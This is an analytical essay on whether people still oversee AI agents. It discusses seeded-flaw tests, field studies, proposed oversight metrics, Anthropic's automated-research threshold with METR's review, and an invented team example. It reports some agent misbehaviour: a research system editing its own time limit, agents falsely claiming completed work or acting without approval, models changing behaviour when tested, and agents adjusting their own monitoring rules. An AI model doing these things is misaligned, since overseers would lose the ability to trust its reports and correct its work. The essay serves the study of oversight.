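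The choice of flaws matters as much as their number. Organisers can plant only the errors they think of, and a team that catches misplaced decimal points may still miss a bad assumption. Seeding flaws also works only when there is a right answer. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors would not have detected the agent's influence on the 50 analysts, because neither option was an error.

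An organisation could test for that kind of influence by borrowing the trial's method. It would give reviewers old cases, randomly select which reasonable option the agent favours in each, and count how often the reviewers choose that option. Doing this with live decisions would be hard to justify to the board, because chance would influence its policy.

### What people look at when they supervise agents

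These tests show whether supervision works, but field studies better explain why it fails. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, like running an analysis or making a plot. The team examines the results and logs after the agents finish, rather than watching the agents continuously.

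Some results looked finished, but closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or relied on a flawed reference. In science this matters even if the answer happens to be right, because other scientists must be able to trust the method. Passi and Singh argue that people who give an agent a goal delegate discretion as well as action. When an agent reports that it "cleaned the data", it may have made a series of unreported judgements about which measurements count, much like the four decisions in the farming analysis.

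In an earlier case, the company Sakana AI's system for automating research had a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the final result would have had no reason to object.

The biologists found these problems partly because it was their job to find them. A researcher who wants a plot for tomorrow's meeting has less time to read the logs and is probably less interested in them. Passi and Singh don't measure how often agents fail or how often people miss the failures, so their fieldwork is better evidence of how faulty work gets past a check of the output than of how often it does.

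Software developers take shortcuts when they check an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time and usually give the right answer if the agent is good. But the agent may depart from its plan when it runs into an error, and tests, which the agent sometimes writes itself, cover only what their writer thought to check.

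Pistillo and colleagues quote a leading AI company's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". A seeded-flaw test could show what developers miss when they do this. One planted change would do something the plan doesn't mention, and another would contain a bug the tests don't cover. A developer who reads only the plan and the test results would miss both.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied failures from the users' side, using 163,487 posts about AI agents written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent did the job in a way the user hadn't wanted, such as taking a consequential action without approval or claiming to have done something it hadn't. Software found at least one such failure in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories.

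That is fewer than 3% of the posts, but it isn't a failure rate. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and they can't post about failures they didn't notice. The software also found only about two-thirds of the failures when the researchers compared it with human readers.

Mittal and colleagues then showed concrete examples of these failures to 73 experienced users. Participants thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who merely found it plausible. This may be because experience teaches people what to look for or, more simply, because only people who noticed a failure could report having experienced it. The study collected opinions about how noticeable failures are, but planting failures could test whether reviewers notice them. The results suggest that such a test should include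 severe failures that are hard to notice, since using only mild, obvious ones would overstate reviewers' ability.

Participants also forgot many failures until they saw an example. An organisation that surveys its staff once a year about agent misbehaviour will therefore miss some of the failures they noticed, in addition to those they never noticed.

### Does agent design weaken oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem lies partly in how companies design agents. The user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. It asks for permission so often that she gets used to approving, and it produces plans, reasoning and logs faster than she can read them. Companies judge their agents mainly by speed and accuracy on tasks, and seldom by whether a person could follow what happened. The user's skills also fade, and Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades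 the overseer".

Companies may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent, which could create a feedback loop. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will produce more of them, and users will check even less. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, most people rated advisers that misled them as helpful, which makes this more plausible. An agent could also learn which failures people seldom notice and become more likely to fail in those ways.

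The evidence for the separate steps is stronger than the evidence for the whole argument. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop only as a possibility. Nobody has followed a group of agent users for a year and measured how many planted errors they catch over that time. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupted it more often per turn than new users did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone stops paying attention.

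The best reply is that better interfaces and selective review can restore oversight. People don't need to see everything an agent does if software can direct them to what matters. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes in a week and 20 contain a serious flaw. Reviewers who skim all 1,000 and catch 20% of the flaws will find four. If they spend the same time on 100 changes and catch 90% of the flaws in those, they will do better as long as the 100 include at least five of the flaws. A random selection would include two on average, so the software has to do better than chance, but it can miss up to 15 of the 20.

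A better interface might show the analyst whether her recommendation depended on choices she had barely considered. In the farming analysis, four choices with two options each make only 16 possible analyses, so an agent could run all of them and show her which ones meet the board's threshold. Turner suggests telling the agent in its standing instructions to make such choices explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

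Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this reply. Their own proposals include grouping related actions for review together, automating checks that need no judgement, and having users record their own view before they see the agent's. But they object that tools aren't enough. An explanation is one more thing for a tired person to read, it can be wrong, and it can anchor her to the agent's answer. No interface can give her more time or remove a target that rewards her for approving quickly. There is also some evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so companies may be reluctant to build them.

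In the trial, participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, which gives some reason to doubt that recording a view first would be enough. They resisted more often than participants in general, but possibly because people who take a side early have stronger opinions. Recording a view might work better than this result suggests, since a view mentioned in conversation is easier to drop than one recorded in a form that colleagues will read. A trial that randomly assigned people to write down their choice first would test whether doing so helps.

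Selective review can also seem more effective than it is if organisers plant flaws only in the work that reaches a person. In the example above, reviewers might catch 90% of the flaws in the 100 selected changes. But if those changes contain only five of the 20 real flaws, the organisation is catching about 22% of the total. Organisers therefore have to plant flaws among all 1,000 changes before the software makes its selection, and count every flaw that no person sees as a miss.

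## Rules proposed for noticing that control has moved

Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set a reporting standard for AI companies, and they offer a starting set of measures. The first test they want companies to report on is planting flaws in all of an organisation's work before software selects what people see. Proposals like this show what people think they could measure, but they can't show where control lies. A company's own policy shows what it is prepared to act on.

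### What each measure would catch

The miss rate is the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If review stopped working, this rate would rise even if people still approved every change. Apollo Research has already tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who read what the monitors flag. The miss rate can stay the same while the work of catching flaws shifts from people to software. It is 10% if monitors catch half of the flaws and people catch 80% of the rest, and also 10% if monitors catch 90% and people catch nothing. Companies would have to report the human catch rate separately to show the difference.

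Another measure is the time from an agent's action to a person's fix. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the person started looking, so having more people watch for alerts would hardly have helped.

The same measure would show when reviewers are overloaded. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish, though they would presumably speed up in an emergency. But an action that nobody flags has no recorded time, so a monitor that finds only obvious problems can make a company look quick. Agents that close flags themselves would also shorten the average, and Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately.

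Companies would report the autonomy level of each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring similar reports on autonomy levels. The flag would reveal concentrated delegation that a company-wide average hides. A company could avoid the flag by leaving one trivial task in each line to a person, or by defining the lines so broadly that each includes some human work.

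An agent that picks its own experiments can't do much if it has to ask before running them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want to know how much computing power agents may spend freely, and what access they have to training runs and tests. This information could give an early warning, because somebody has to grant the budget before an agent can use it. The spending limit has to cover groups of agents too, because thirty agents that may each spend $100 can together run a $3,000 experiment that nobody approved. A spending limit doesn't catch cheap actions, such as deleting a test.

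A reserved decision is one that an organisation commits to leaving to people, however capable its AI systems become. Candidates include starting a costly training run, releasing a model and relaxing the monitoring of agents. If the organisation published a list of these decisions, outsiders could see when one was removed. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't named them.

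The list protects only formal authority, so the proposal includes planting flawed requests among those that people have to approve and counting how many they reject. A company could also keep to the list while defeating its purpose, for example by splitting one large training run into several that are each too small to need approval.

Companies would also describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision. The descriptions would show how the limits failed. The number of cases would be much less informative, because a company that looks harder will find more.

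### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if reviewers work as before, because agents produce more or because each decision has larger consequences. It can also narrow, because agents leave detailed logs, can work under constant monitoring that people wouldn't tolerate, and may free researchers to spend more time on review. They don't claim to know whether the gap will widen or narrow, and they propose more than a dozen metrics to find out.

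Some of these metrics, such as the number of researchers and the share of research budgets spent on capital rather than labour, are broader than those of Pistillo and colleagues. To measure oversight, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how much people use AI in high-stakes decisions. Retrospective studies of how well oversight worked would take the most effort. A company that collects only the easy metrics will therefore know who was supposed to oversee what, but not whether they caught the errors.

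Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. Increased use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if people are also finding more defects in AI-generated work. They suggest giving governments confidential reports, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. The totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company that had delegated far more than the others.

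Pistillo and colleagues cite an October 2026 RAND paper on automated AI research for the idea that an agent's level of autonomy helps determine how much oversight it needs. Autonomy therefore belongs on the demand side of Chan and colleagues' gap, so two companies with the same amount of review could be in very different positions if their agents differ in autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues also cite RAND, among other sources, for the warning that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. If they do, adding a second monitor would help less than its own test score suggests.

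The delegation framework of Tomašev and colleagues is useful earlier, when somebody is about to delegate. A team that followed it would record who may decide what, who answers for the result and how to reverse the delegation. Without that record, people could later disagree about whether they had delegated a decision at all, but the record wouldn't show whether oversight works.

A measure also needs a level at which somebody has to act. Anthropic has set one for the speed of AI progress.

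### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because research has been automated.

The acceleration route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

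Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year. At double the rate, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces Anthropic's October 2024 wording, which used the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024 as the baseline. Under the current wording, somebody has to judge when AI's contribution to research became significant. Choosing a later date could bring faster, AI-assisted progress into the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach. Fixed dates avoid this, though the period they cover can become a poor comparison if conditions change for other reasons.

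On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on observations of current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with two earlier versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

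This is a good argument for allowing expectations to count. If a company waits for a full year of doubled progress, it may make a year of decisions before it reaches the threshold for being more careful. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

### METR's assessment and the redactions

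METR, the outside evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people there for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

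The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

A threshold of 2 falls well inside that interval, so the index can't show whether Anthropic is above or below it. In August, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

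METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from public evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

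Risk is practically the same at 1.97 as at 2. But if preparations start only at 2, a company has a reason to argue about whether the figure has reached 2. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding requirements, may be sensible.

Because of the redactions, readers can see METR's conclusions but not most of its strongest evidence. Keeping the details from competitors is reasonable if the aim is to manage the speed of AI progress. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different one, and the public can't tell how different.

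The missing material includes the forecasts for future models on which Anthropic based its November decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration can continue. He also notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue for one jump and no lasting change of pace. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of how much computing power goes to safety work dropped out of the assessment midway.

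METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That is much better than a report with undisclosed redactions. Chan and colleagues and Pistillo and colleagues both propose confidential disclosure to auditors or a government body, which would let more people check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

### Why speed is a poor measure of control

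A research team could double its speed and stay in control if agents ran the experiments but people designed them and could still judge the results. Control can also move without any gain in speed. The gallbladder robot took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon, so a speed threshold would not have detected the handover.

Speed still affects control, probably more than a factor of 2 suggests. Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in the effective speed of researchers. Progress comes partly from training models with more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, researchers' output has to grow by the square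 of the algorithmic speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new improvements become harder to find, but she stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

If the work that needs checking also grew tenfold, the overseer with forty hours who could once check all 20 of her tasks would have 200 and could check only a tenth of them. The amount of work to check may not grow that much, since researchers can think faster without producing more for others to read. But a company that had only doubled its rate of progress could still be producing far more work than its reviewers can check.

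Anthropic's planned measures for this threshold include ambitious security projects, tests of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development, with AI systems searching the logs for problems. The logs could help someone reconstruct how control had moved. A control threshold would need a different kind of limit, such as requiring people to catch at least 80% of planted flaws and to be able to restore the last safe version within a day.

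### Six months in one software team

In an invented example, five programmers run a booking service for clinics. They work on the booking page, billing and appointment reminders. Each of these three lines of work has five tasks: choosing the next job, and writing, testing, reviewing and merging the code. Over six months, the team delegates parts of the reminder work and changes nothing else.

| Month | New delegation | Who executes | Who reviews | Who decides |
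|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | People | People | People |
| 1 | Writing code from short requests | Agent | People | People |
| 2 | Writing and running tests | Agent | People, using the agent's test results | People |
| 3 | Reviewing changes | Agent | Second agent; people read what it flags | People |
| 4 | Merging changes that pass review | Agent | Second agent; people read what it flags | Agent merges; people choose jobs and approve releases |
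| 5 | Choosing the next job | Agent | Second agent; people read what it flags | Agent chooses and merges; people approve releases |
| 6 | Adjusting the rules for what gets flagged | Agent | Second agent; people read what the new rules flag | Agent also sets the rules; people approve releases |

The team also measures the following things. It has reserved two decisions for people from the start: approving releases and changing what gets flagged.

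| Measure for reminders, unless stated | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws caught; alarm at 70% or less | 90% | 88% | 84% | 77% | 69% | 66% | 58% | Month 4 |
| The same figure; alarm if it falls 10 points in a month | – | −2 | −4 | −7 | −8 | −3 | −8 | Never |
| Hours from action to fix; alarm above 24 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | Never |
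| AI-led share of tasks in all three lines; alarm at 50% | 0% | 7% | 13% | 20% | 27% | 33% | 33% | Never |
| AI leads every task in the line | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Month 5 |
| Monthly spending without approval; alarm above $500 | $0 | $100 | $100 | $200 | $300 | $800 | $800 | Month 5 |
| Team delegates a reserved decision | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Month 6 |
| Agent takes a reserved decision without permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

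The team gets its first alarm in month 4, from the planted flaws, but only because it compares the catch rate with a fixed limit. The monthly comparison uses the same results and never triggers an alarm. The time to a fix falls sharply in month 3 because the second agent flags problems within minutes. People stop reading every change that same month, but a manager who saw only the time to a fix would think things had improved.

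In month 6, the record of breaches stays empty because people found the flags annoying and gave the agent permission to adjust the rules. Somebody would have to compare each new delegation with the list of reserved decisions to notice that the team has broken its own commitment.

The numbers are made up, so they can't show which measure works best in practice. If the second agent had been an excellent reviewer, the catch rate might have risen throughout. The first alarms would then have come in month 5, when people no longer chose what to build. The table of roles would give a warning before either alarm, because the "Who reviews" column changes in month 3. A simple rule could require the team to run a test whenever review or a decision passes from people to an agent, before delegating anything else.

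When an alarm goes off, the team should assess the whole arrangement afresh, as the FDA does in a De Novo review, because checking only the latest step would repeat the original mistake. The team should also hold a takeover drill to see whether people could run the reminders themselves.

### False alarms, gaming and cost

The catch rates in the table are the true rates, which the team wouldn't know exactly. If it planted 100 flaws a month, it would have about a one-in-15 chance of a premature alarm in month 3, when the true rate is 77%. In month 4, when the true rate is 69%, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the problem. The chance of missing it in both month 4 and month 5 would be about 6%.

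More measures mean more false alarms. If a team watches eight measures and each gives a false alarm in 5% of months, at least one will go off in about a third of months, assuming the errors are independent. People will soon ignore the alarms if every one stops work. It makes more sense for the first alarm to trigger a check that takes little effort, such as another round of planted flaws, and for a pause to require confirmation. An agent that can do irreversible harm is an exception, because the confirmation might come too late.

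The tests also take time. If each flaw takes 15 minutes to create and 10 to review, 100 flaws a month take about 42 hours, or 5% of the working time of five people. That seems reasonable for a service that holds patient records but excessive for one that makes charts. Agents could write the flaws in less staff time, but a reviewing agent built on the same model might find them unusually easy to spot.

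A company that reports on itself can also choose easy flaws or redraw its categories of work. It may mislead people unintentionally. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Outside evaluators can reduce these problems if they choose the flaws and the work to be tested. But they need access, and a company that grants it voluntarily can also limit it.

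### Whether handing over control can be justified

Suppose an agent catches 95% of planted flaws and people catch 70%. If people keep reviewing alone, they miss six times as many flaws as the agent would. Those who favour handing over control once a system is more reliable than its overseers would see no reason to accept the extra misses. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that more capable AI systems could make fewer errors than people and be better at oversight.

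They should want a direct comparison on the same cases, run by outsiders, that uses disguised tests and includes rare kinds of error. They would also need to know whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, and standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

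Another problem is that some decisions are too rare to provide a long track record. To be 95% confident that a system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one decision in 1,000, someone would have to see about 3,000 decisions in a row without a serious mistake. A large company could collect that many code reviews quickly, but it might decide whether to release a powerful new model only a few times a year. It would never have a comparable record for the decisions where a mistake could do the most harm.

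Others think that people should never delegate certain decisions. Some object because of the risk. Strong enough evidence of reliability might change their minds, but nobody can currently provide it for rare and irreversible decisions. Others object that the people affected by a decision, or someone who answers to them, have a right to make it. Few citizens would give up their vote to a program that had proved better at predicting which policies work. A record of reliability doesn't answer this second objection, but the people who raise it would care about evidence that humans had stopped exercising real judgement.

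If people approved 18 out of 20 seriously flawed proposals planted as a test, reserving the decision for them would protect little besides their formal authority. Supporters of reserving decisions for people could reasonably reply that people need more time and independent advice, but a company would have to pay for both and repeat the test to see whether they had helped.

The case for handing over control is strongest for work that people can test and reverse, such as reviewing changes to the reminders, and weakest for decisions about the monitoring itself. An agent that adjusts the rules for what gets flagged also influences which of its own mistakes people hear about. If it gets those rules wrong, the team may lose the evidence that would have revealed the error. The team therefore has good reason to keep control of those rules, even if the agent has been more reliable than people at everything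 else.
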